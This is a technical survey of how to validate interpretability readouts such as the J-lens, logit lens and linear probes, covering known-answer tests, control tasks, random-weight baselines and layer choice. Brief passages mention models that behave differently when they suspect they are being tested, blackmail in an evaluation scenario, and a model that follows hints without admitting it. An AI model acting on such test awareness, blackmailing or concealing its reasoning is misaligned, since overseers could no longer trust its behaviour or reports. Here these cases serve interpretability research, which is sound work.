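*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains the most systematic known-answer tests of the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts: multi-step facts, associations, translation, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Every intermediate concept the lens should find is a single-token word that is absent from the prompt and differs from the predicted output. They applied the lens at one position in each prompt.

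An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it ranks among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered. To avoid choosing a single k, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against log k and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If k ran from 1 to 1,000, for example, an intermediate would contribute 0.67 if its best rank were 10 and 0.33 if it were 100.

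The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the lenses are read at a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept, so a lens trained to predict the output has little chance of recovering it. A hit at any layer counts, which gives every lens many chances to succeed, so the differences between lenses are more informative than the scores themselves.

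Anthropic released the prompts, and the author of *The Jacobian lens* ran them on Qwen3.5-0.8B with a lens fitted on 100 prompts:

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Arithmetic | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Translation | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again scored higher on all six. This is useful support from outside Anthropic, though it comes from one person's tutorial and uses the developers' own prompts. Both lenses scored close to zero in the last two rows. The tutorial's explanation is that these tasks are hard for such a small model, which is plausible, but a weak lens could also produce these scores. Nanda, who replicated several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, recommends these tests as a check on any new J-lens and advises writing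 prompts that the model can solve without first reasoning in text.

Known-answer tests can also compare versions of one lens. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a sparsified J-lens recovered more intermediates than the ordinary J-lens on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B, with fewer irrelevant tokens.

What a low score means depends on the known answer chosen. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* scored its lens on the model's next token and on the tokens one to five places further on, but not on intermediate concepts the model uses without stating them. A poor score on the next token agrees with Anthropic's own results. The poor score on later tokens is more troubling, because the J-lens averages over effects on future positions, but it doesn't show whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts in GPT-2.

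### Whether the model uses the concept

A lens may find "spider" even if the model never uses it to reach "eight". To test for use, Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-step factual prompts and swapped the intermediate concept for another of the same kind, such as spider for ant. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt was one trial, the Wilson intervals are 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two, so the apparent gain with model size is uncertain.

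On the multi-step prompts in the six-set comparison, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution (measured by KL divergence) about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either of the other lenses.

Nanda considers another explanation for such results. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" and reach Paris without first identifying France. But Gurnee and colleagues found that exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier than exchanging the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda finds that persuasive, though on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B the two exchanges worked about equally well. The distinction matters for claims about how the model reasons but hardly matters for checking a pipeline.

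A test that predicts the order in which concepts appear is harder to pass by chance. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediates are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, the three numbers reached the top of the J-lens in that order as depth increased. A lens that picked up all three numbers for an unrelated reason would have a one-in-six chance of matching the order.

### Positive controls for probes

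A positive control is a test that must succeed if the equipment works. For a probe, this means testing for a property that is certain to be in the activation. The simplest is the identity of the current token. Gurnee and colleagues note that the residual stream encodes little else in the first layer.

To run the control, the researcher picks perhaps 20 common tokens, collects early-layer activations at their positions, trains a linear probe to tell the tokens apart, and tests it on new text. Accuracy should be close to 100%. If it isn't, the researcher can train the same kind of probe to predict the preceding token, and another to predict the following one. Near-perfect accuracy for the preceding token would mean the code reads one position too early.

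Token identity is such a strong signal that testing for it mainly checks the extraction code. A harder control uses a property closer to the one under study. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, and tested each on 24 examples. Text that had the property moved the probe's score by three to six standard deviations, while an instruction to imagine the property moved it by at most about one.

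Their experiment shows that a control that works for a probe can fail for a lens. Sentences in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking because the model had encoded the tense without activating the word for it.

A probe that is accurate on its own labels may still fail to find a particular fact. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a probe separated true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy, but it detected the true answer in only 14 of the 29 cases, while the J-lens detected it in 25.

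### Models with a built-in algorithm

In an ordinary model, the researcher only assumes that the answer requires the intermediate result. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption in *Tracr* by building models from programs. Their compiler produces model weights from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and the other parts of a transformer. They name probes among the methods that researchers could test on such models.

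One compiled program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". If the count includes the current token, the input x, a, c, x should give 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first active layer sets a variable, is_x, to 1 wherever the token is "x". The next attention layer averages is_x over the positions so far. Each variable has its own dimension of the residual stream, so the researcher knows where it is and in which layer it appears.

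A probe for the fraction should do poorly before the attention layer and well after it. A probe for is_x would succeed even at the input, because the embedding already has a separate dimension for each token. That success wouldn't be evidence of when the model computes is_x, and in an ordinary model the mistake of treating it as evidence would be hard to notice.

The program also gives a known value for the J-lens matrix. The fraction at position t' is the average of is_x over t' positions, so its derivative with respect to is_x at each of those positions is 1/t'. For three tokens, leaving out the start marker, the six position pairs give 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3. Their average is 0.5, so the entry of J that maps is_x to the fraction should be 0.5. This tests derivatives through attention, which the identity check at the target layer cannot do.

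The main objection to compiled models is that they look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and variables never share dimensions. Tracr also leaves out normalisation, so its models can't test that part of a lens. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by training new transformers to follow the compiled ones. During training, they copied an activation from one input's run into another's, at matching components in both models, and penalised any difference between the models' outputs. They also did this in the new model's components that should play no part in the algorithm, and penalised any change in its output. This produced 86 small models, each with a known algorithm and more natural weights.

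This training does not always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used the same procedure on 30 further programs, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. One more program didn't compile in time, which left eight. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels what 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits do, so that researchers can test explanations written by AI agents.

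Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform one task each. They suggest treating the benchmark as a minimum, since a method that fails on it won't be reliable on large models. That is reasonable for circuit-search methods, which the benchmark was mainly built to test, and fairly reasonable for probes. It works less well for lenses, which need a vocabulary containing a word for the concept. No token in the counting program's vocabulary means "fraction", so failing to name that concept doesn't show that a lens is faulty. The benchmark also assigns variables to whole components, so researchers can use it to decide where to train a probe but not to check which direction the probe should find.

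### What a failed test can mean

When a known-answer test fails, the code is the first thing to check. After the exact checks, the tester can run a published lens on the model it was made for and try to reproduce a published reading. If that works but their own lens fails, the problem is probably in how their lens was fitted. Passing a known-answer test is weaker evidence about the code, because a lens that is off by one layer could still show Italy somewhere between layers 18 and 26.

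If the code is sound, the model may have reached the answer another way, by memorising the whole statement or by using a concept without bringing up its name. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. The model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the J-lens readouts. When they asked which part of speech would come next, the word appeared at three positions in the same passage. A tester can therefore try a prompt that requires the concept itself, not just behaviour consistent with it.

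The concept may also have no token of its own. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into digits, so a lens has no single entry for twenty-two. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the intermediate concept reached the top ten on 126 multi-step prompts. The J-lens did well on single-token words, but its success rate fell sharply with word length, and averaging the scores of a word's pieces didn't help. For photosynthesis, the best it showed was "phot".

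Their alternative, the template lens, uses a list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it, and the average activation at the end of those passages becomes the word's direction. The template lens's success rate stayed roughly constant for intermediates of one to four tokens, so it can help check whether a J-lens failed only because the word was too long. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate, and it can only return words on its list.

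## Control tests, which show what a readout scores when there is nothing to find

A readout can pass a known-answer test without detecting the concept. A probe may respond only to individual words, and a lens may put common tokens near the top for every prompt. A control test measures how well a readout can score through such shortcuts alone. The researcher removes or scrambles the information the readout is meant to detect, keeps everything else the same, and scores the readout the same way. Different controls remove different information, so a readout can pass one and fail another.

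### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reads grammar from the activations or learns the task by itself. Their probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For the control, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the training and test text counted as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such labels. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then define

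`selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels`

They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

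The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags, but it also memorised random tags far better, so its small lead may come from its extra capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorisation and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help. The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and there a network scored higher on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

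Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its accuracy on random tags fell more, from 71.2% to 65.2%, so selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Word identity is easier to read in the first layer, which may explain that layer's slightly higher accuracy.

Some researchers use a simpler control that shuffles the labels across individual examples, but this tests something different. If every example has its own random label, nothing a probe learns in training applies to new examples, so every probe scores at chance on the test set, however much it has memorised. A shuffle can expose test examples that leaked into the training set, but it can't measure a probe's capacity to memorise words. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* blurs this difference by describing control tasks simply as random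 labels. It also overstates what high selectivity shows, taking it to mean that a probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property. A probe that detects spiders by the word "web" would also have high selectivity, because random labels break the link with "web" as well as the link with spiders.

Later papers object to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but argues that these labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, yet the control gives it the same tag everywhere. The ideal model for the control memorises each word's tag and assigns the most frequent tag to any word it hasn't seen. Real tagging also depends on context, so the control accuracy doesn't show how well the probe could tag words without help from the representation.

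In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity contradicted the paper's other tests. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. If it did, a probe should learn random tags equally well from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's results count against this, since the same kind of linear probe scored six points lower on random tags with ELMo's second layer than with its first.

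*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and a probe trained on the blocks sent so far compresses the next one. With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the total is a little over 100 bits if the probe learns the rule after 100 labels and over 700 bits if it needs 700, even if the final accuracy is the same. According to the paper, this measure doesn't require the careful choice of probe settings that selectivity does.

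Random labels are most useful when they leave a suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

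A made-up example shows why an ordinary shuffle would miss this. Suppose that half the states come from an early position, where 80% succeed, and half from a late one, where 20% succeed. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A probe that detects only position scores

`0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80`

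Shuffling labels across all states gives a control score of 0.50, so the probe appears to have a selectivity of 0.30. Shuffling only among states at the same position keeps the 80% and 20% rates, so the control also scores 0.80 and the selectivity is zero. The paper used this within-position shuffle, and all 50 of its main probes still scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes were reading something beyond position.

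### The input as a baseline

A probe can score higher on the real labels than on random ones and still reveal nothing about what the model's layers do, because the property may already be in the input. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer runs.

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) describes such a case in Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. The prompts placed positive or negative adjectives in fixed templates. Leung used 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing, and no test adjective occurred in the training prompts. The probe classified every test prompt correctly from the embeddings alone, and its accuracy stayed at or near 100% through all the layers. Keeping the word lists separate didn't prevent this, because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings,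 so a probe trained on "wonderful" can classify "glorious" before the first layer has processed it.

Leung had also run a control with shuffled labels, which did not reveal the problem. Selectivity peaked at 0.73, which is suspiciously high. With two equally common classes, a shuffled control should score about 0.5, so even a perfect probe should have a selectivity of only about 0.5. Here the control scored 0.27, well below chance. An unlucky shuffle could produce this, because sentiment is such a strong signal here that a control probe that happens to learn it backwards gets most of the test prompts wrong. Averaging over many shuffles would remove this effect.

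Leung then chose a label that no single word gives away. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. A linear probe on averaged embeddings can only add up a contribution from each word. Let p and q be the contributions of a positive and a negative adjective, n that of "not", and c everything else. To get all four cases right, the probe needs

`p + c > 0` and `q + n + c > 0` for the positive cases,

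`q + c < 0` and `p + n + c < 0` for the negative cases.

Adding the two positive conditions gives p + q + n + 2c > 0, while adding the two negative ones gives p + q + n + 2c < 0. Both can't be true, so no such probe exists. (The allowance for "everything else" also covers the effect of averaging over prompts of slightly different length.)

On 64 new test prompts, the probe scored exactly 0.500 (chance) on the embeddings, 0.73 at layer 4 and 1.000 at layer 8. The layers must have combined the two words in a way that makes the result linearly readable. A perfect score on 64 prompts is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 94%, but the jump from chance is far too large to be noise. The evidence comes from a single blog post by Leung, who provides code to reproduce it.

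Lenses need a similar baseline. If a concept is closely associated with a word in the prompt, its token may rank high even when the lens is applied to the first layer. A high rank at a middle layer is informative only if the token ranks much lower at the first layer.

### Randomised weights

Randomising a model's weights removes everything it learned in training but leaves its architecture intact. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output. A map that looks the same for trained and random weights can't be showing what the classifier learned.

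Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

- In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding.
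- The last used the weights that Pythia's developers had saved before any training.

They also replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawing new noise each time a token occurred. They meant this to destroy any structure the autoencoder could find.

Each autoencoder's score came from a sample of 100 of its features. A large Llama model described each feature from example texts, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts. Features from random models often scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the noise version scored near chance. The random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, but the gap between them and the trained models narrowed as the models grew. A researcher who ran this control only on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that the metric reliably distinguishes trained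 models from random ones.

But features in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A random network still passes along information about its input tokens, so a description such as "responds to the word *river*" can be accurate even though the model has learned nothing.

A probe for a property of single words should do well even on a model with random weights, so only its advantage on the trained model counts as evidence that the model learned the property. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which limiting the probe's training examples helped to separate trained representations from random ones.

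For a lens, the most useful version would randomise the layers, keep the trained embedding and unembedding, and fit the lens again. If the unembedding were random too, every readout would be meaningless, so a low score would prove little. Random layers could not look up Italy from the prompt about the boot-shaped country, so any hits would come from associations already present in the embeddings or from a scoring rule that is too generous. The random weights should also match the trained ones in scale, because Heap and colleagues found that random models matched in this way behaved more like the trained model than the model from before training did.

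Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders only, so their results don't show how a lens would do.

### Scrambled pairing

Scrambled pairing, which scores each readout against another prompt's answer, is the cheapest control, because it needs no new model runs.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) used it in a study of filler tokens, which are meaningless dots or counting sequences placed between a question and its answer. Two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, answer some questions better with filler. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on one set of equations rose from 31% to 61%. The filler text contains no reasoning, so Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate steps in the activations.

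One example question from Brauer and colleagues includes the equations ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79. The model has to go from 51 to 102, then 81, 243 and finally 164. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the network. They subtracted each token's average probability across examples from its probability in the given example, then summed the differences over all layers and positions. They then checked whether each step was among the five highest-scoring numbers. The table covers 1,824 runs in which DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

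| Step | In the example | Own readout | Another example's readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number given in the question | 51 | 21.9% | 1.3% |
| First product | 102 | 41.8% | 1.7% |
| Middle value | 81 | 94.8% | 1.3% |
| Second product | 243 | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Answer | 164 | 65.0% | 0.6% |

The middle value falls from 94.8% to 1.3%, so the result can't come from numbers that are common across the whole task. The readout isn't just copying the question either, because the one number in the table that the question states is the hardest to find. The logit lens also has no trained parameters that could do the arithmetic itself, which is an advantage over a probe here. (The models ran in 4-bit form, but a check at higher precision on another task gave similar readouts.)

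Scrambling can't show whether the readout contains the middle value itself or something closely related to it, because a random partner differs from the original in every number. Pairing examples that share some of their numbers would be stricter. Brauer and colleagues did something similar in an intervention on 409 pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but different middle values. They copied the model's stored attention data for the filler from one question's run into the other's. The answer that matched the copied value rose from a typical rank of 236 to 15, but the model switched to that answer in only 6.4% of cases, so the filler influences the answer without fully determining it.

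Including only correct answers can also lower a readout's score. In another task, the model adds two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With ten dots of filler, both numbers were the readout's top two in 34.0% of DeepSeek V3's correct runs and 55.4% of its incorrect ones. When the model fails, it usually hasn't formed the sum, so the sum is less likely to displace either number from the top two.

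Brauer and colleagues also gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked which numbers the first model was thinking about. On the same task, this judge named both numbers in 82.3% of DeepSeek V3's correct runs, compared with 35.2% for the top two numbers alone. With another example's list, its success rate was zero. But a list that contains "tungsten" might simply remind the judge that tungsten's atomic number is 74, and scrambling removes that clue along with the number. Two further controls address this:

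- When Brauer and colleagues removed every token that wasn't a number, the judge's success rate fell to 36.4%.
- When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39.2%.

They conclude that the judge picks from candidates in the list and doesn't supply its own. Given the 39.2%, this seems only partly true. The correct numbers were no longer in those lists, so the judge must have worked them out from other tokens, most likely the names of elements. A readout with a language model as judge needs both this control and scrambled pairing.

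### Common tokens and the GPT-2 comparison

A lens can also score well by ranking common tokens first. Suppose a test has 60 prompts, and in 35 of them the correct token is a comma or "the". A lens that always puts those two first gives the correct token a median rank of 2 or better, even though it ignores the prompt. To measure this effect, the researcher can average the lens's output over unrelated prompts, rank the tokens by that average, and score this fixed ranking on every test prompt.

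Subtracting the average, as Brauer and colleagues do, removes much of the problem but can also remove real information. When the filler was ten dots, the subtraction raised the Sonnet judge's success rate from 73.8% to 82.4%. When the filler was a counting sequence, it lowered a weaker judge's success rate by up to 11.5 points, because some of the numbers in the filler were also intermediate values.

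Token frequency mattered in the failed replication on GPT-2, the forum post whose code had passed its exact checks. The replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). Each lens's score at a layer was the median rank it gave the model's own top token over 60 prompts held out from the fit.

On the small model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. The logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands at most layers and reached single digits only at the last one. On the medium model, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The post counts layer 0 as a win for the J-lens but lists the ranks there as 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would be another narrow loss unless the two figures are swapped.

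Three further changes did not reverse the result. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed almost nothing, and leaving out the first positions of each sequence improved the ranks but did not win at any layer. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J seemed to help, but this was the false win that came from nine filler tokens. Those entries belonged to two dimensions of the residual stream that are known to have extremely large values in GPT-2, so the largest entries in J were a poor guide to what the layer encodes.

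The author also measured the effect of frequency directly. Both lenses end with the same final step, which adds a fixed amount, or bias, to each token's score whatever the prompt. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing it worsened the median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median of about 25,000, and the J-lens without the bias did worse than that. Much of the logit lens's good score also came from frequency, but it still did better than the J-lens at every layer.

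The J-lens isn't meant to recover the next token, so it is no surprise that it does worse than the logit lens there. It is harder to dismiss that it also does worse on the tokens one to five places further on. At layer 9 of the small model, its log-probability for those later tokens was 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's, so it typically gave them a probability several thousand times smaller.

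A log-probability score falls sharply when a readout is confidently wrong, so a large gap doesn't show how often the J-lens ranked the right token near the top. The result for the small model also comes from only one layer.

The post also wrongly claims that the gap on future tokens widened with model size. On GPT-2 medium, the gaps ran from about 5.0 nats at the nearest token to about 7.3 at the furthest, all smaller than the 8 to 9 nats on the small model. Within the medium model, the gap grew with the token's distance. In any case, two models of different depth can't establish a trend with size.

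The lens was fitted on far fewer sequences than Anthropic's 1,000 prompts, but the results didn't change between 30 and 150 sequences, so the small fit probably doesn't explain the whole result. The author is a self-described beginner who used AI to write all the code, which is a reason for caution about the parts that the exact checks don't cover, such as scoring. GPT-2 also suits the logit lens unusually well, as the author points out. The post is good evidence that the J-lens predicts text poorly in GPT-2, but it leaves open whether the lens finds intermediate concepts there. Running Anthropic's prompt sets on GPT-2 with scrambled answers would test that directly.

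### Criticisms in the invited reviews

Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment on its J-lens paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Of these, Nanda's deals most directly with whether the method works. He finds the paper broadly persuasive, and most of his criticisms are about simpler explanations that its experiments don't rule out.

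Some of the experiments remove a J-lens direction and then let the model write freely, for instance to see whether a model that suspects it is being tested behaves differently without that suspicion. Nanda offers what he calls a boring explanation, which is that the change makes the model less likely to write certain words, and their absence alters what it does. A suitable control would be to ban the same words from the output. If the ban had the same effect, the experiment would provide little evidence about the model's internal state. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because in that experiment the unmodified model avoided blackmail even when it wrote nothing about being tested.

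He has a similar concern about the finding that the J-lens often shows English words for text in other languages. English tokens may have longer vectors in the unembedding, which would make their scores vary more from prompt to prompt and so reach the top ten more often. Subtracting each token's average score wouldn't correct for this unless a researcher also divided by how much that score normally varies.

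Nanda and two colleagues built such comparisons into their replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, for which they fitted a lens on 25 prompts. Besides swapping the intermediate concept, they swapped the final answer, to see whether the lens was merely changing the word the model was about to say. The results were mixed:

| Prompt set | Result in the replication |
|---|---|
| Translation, misspelled words | Replicated |
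| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Multi-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry, arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

On multi-step facts, the effect seemed weak but real when judged by the intermediate alone. The control, which compared the intermediate with the answer, removed the reason to believe it. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but he wrote new prompts for the replication and says he didn't refine them much, so the results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's on these tasks.

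Some criticisms, including Nanda's "Frenchness" explanation, led Anthropic to run further experiments before publication. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned an estimate that about 25 concepts are active at once, because several top tokens may describe the same concept. Additional analyses found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. Counting the tokens in a readout can therefore overstate the number of concepts it contains.

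Nanda's main practical reservation about the J-lens is that he expects many false positives. He recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and asks for data on its error rate. A reader supplied some in a reply to the forum copy of his review. Using an evaluation plan fixed in advance, the reader had tested a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes follows hints without admitting it. As a control, the reader took matching prompts without hints and gave each one the label of its hinted counterpart. The lens scored 0.591 on these prompts (interval 0.532 to 0.659), which the reader calls chance level. If the score is an AUROC, chance is 0.5 and lies outside the interval, so the lens may have been picking up some unrelated difference between the prompts.

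On the real task, the J-lens scored 0.746. A classifier that used only word counts from the text scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set beforehand. These results come from a forum comment about one model, but few other tests of the J-lens include a text-only baseline.

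## Where readouts peak in depth, and how the peak moves with model size

Anyone who uses a probe or a lens has to choose a layer to read, and most researchers choose the peak, the layer where the readout scores highest. Published results give little support for finding the peak in a small model and then using the layer at the same relative depth in a large one. Peak depth differs between models and tasks, and papers measure it in ways that are hard to compare.

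### What a peak is

In the same model, a lens readout can peak at different depths depending on how researchers score it. They can use the rank of a known concept, the share of prompts on which the concept reaches the top ten, or how often the lens's top token matches the model's own.

A lens readout usually peaks at a cell (a layer and a token position). The position depends heavily on the prompt format, so a cell that works for one format may be the wrong place to look in another. Brauer and colleagues compared three formats on DeepSeek V3's equation task, with 500 examples of each. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, one after another at increasing depth. With 25 dots of filler, they appeared in the same order of depth but spread out across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model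 wrote it.

Choosing the best layer also inflates its score. Suppose that a readout has a true accuracy of 80% at all 28 layers of a model, and that the test has 100 prompts. The standard error at each layer is

`√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04`

If errors were independent between layers, the best of the 28 layers would score about 88% on average, although no layer is better than any other. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the best score is actually inflated by less than this. Choosing the layer on practice prompts, as in a known-answer test, avoids the inflation.

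The location of the peak needs an interval too. Resampling provides one:

1. Draw prompts from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set.
2. Recompute the whole curve, using the same sample at every layer, and note which layer is highest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that covers the middle 95% of those layers.

If the text comes from long passages, the researcher should resample whole passages, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a study of GPT-2 small, computed its confidence intervals this way, resampling from 500 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

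If the interval covers half the network, the curve has a plateau, and the index of the best layer means little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained small neural-network probes to detect false statements in a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. On a synthetic dataset, AUROC reached 1.000 across several late blocks (layers). The paper lists blocks 28, 20 and 18 as the best but calls this choice arbitrary. Reporting where such a plateau starts and ends is more useful, for example by listing every layer that scores within one standard error of the best.

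### Converting layer numbers to relative depth

Relative depth is a layer's index divided by the index of the last layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, so layer 19 has a relative depth of 19/27, or 0.70. Gemma-2-9b has 42 layers, numbered 0 to 41, so the matching layer is 0.70 × 41, which rounds to 29. *JLence* applies its interventions at matching relative depths. It edits layers 9 to 19 in models with about 28 layers and layers 14 to 29 in Gemma-2-9b, roughly 0.33 to 0.70 in both cases.

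Converting layer numbers to relative depth can mislead in several ways, the simplest being that papers number layers differently. Some count layers from 1, some divide by the number of layers, and some use Hugging Face's list of hidden states, which starts with the embeddings. "Layer 19" in a 28-layer model can therefore mean a relative depth of 0.67, 0.68 or 0.70. This difference hardly matters, but in a 12-layer model an error of one layer changes relative depth by 0.09.

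Comparing models by relative depth also assumes that every part of the network grows in proportion to the number of layers. Suppose a readout always peaks five layers before the end because the last five layers only prepare the output. The peak would be at 0.55 in a 12-layer model, 0.88 in a 42-layer model and 0.94 in an 80-layer model. A plot of relative depth would show the peak moving later as models grow, although its distance from the output never changed. Both relative depth and distance from the output are therefore worth checking before reporting a trend.

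Gaps between the sampled layers also limit how precisely depth can be measured. The Qwen3-8B lens first showed "Italy" for the boot-shaped country at layer 18, but the next lower layer in the file is layer 9. The country could have become readable anywhere from layer 10 to layer 18, or from 0.29 to 0.51 in relative depth.

### One model, several peaks

Gurnee and colleagues renumber the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, so a layer number is a percentage of depth. They find persistent, abstract concepts in a middle band from about layer 38 to layer 92. Readouts from the first third of the layers are noisy, and those from the last few layers show the next token.

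Several measures change at about the same places, but they don't share a peak:

| Measure of the J-lens | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it predicts the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| How strongly a few tokens stand out (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How long the same token stays on top across positions | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
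| Share of dimensions that the J-lens vectors span | Small | Rises sharply at the start | Rises again |

The J-lens would peak at the end of the network if scored by next-token prediction, but in the middle if scored by the persistence of the top token. At the end of the network, the lens gives no information beyond the model's own output.

The boundaries are approximate because Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers. One step is about 4 points on their scale, so the last sampled layer before 38 is 33. They note that this sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

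The first third of the layers may be noisy because the model has no readable concepts there, or because the J-lens can't read them. The J-lens vectors in these layers are squeezed into a small part of the space, which would make any readout poor. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be missing something, and they also measured the change across layers without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the mixture from one country to the other and measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

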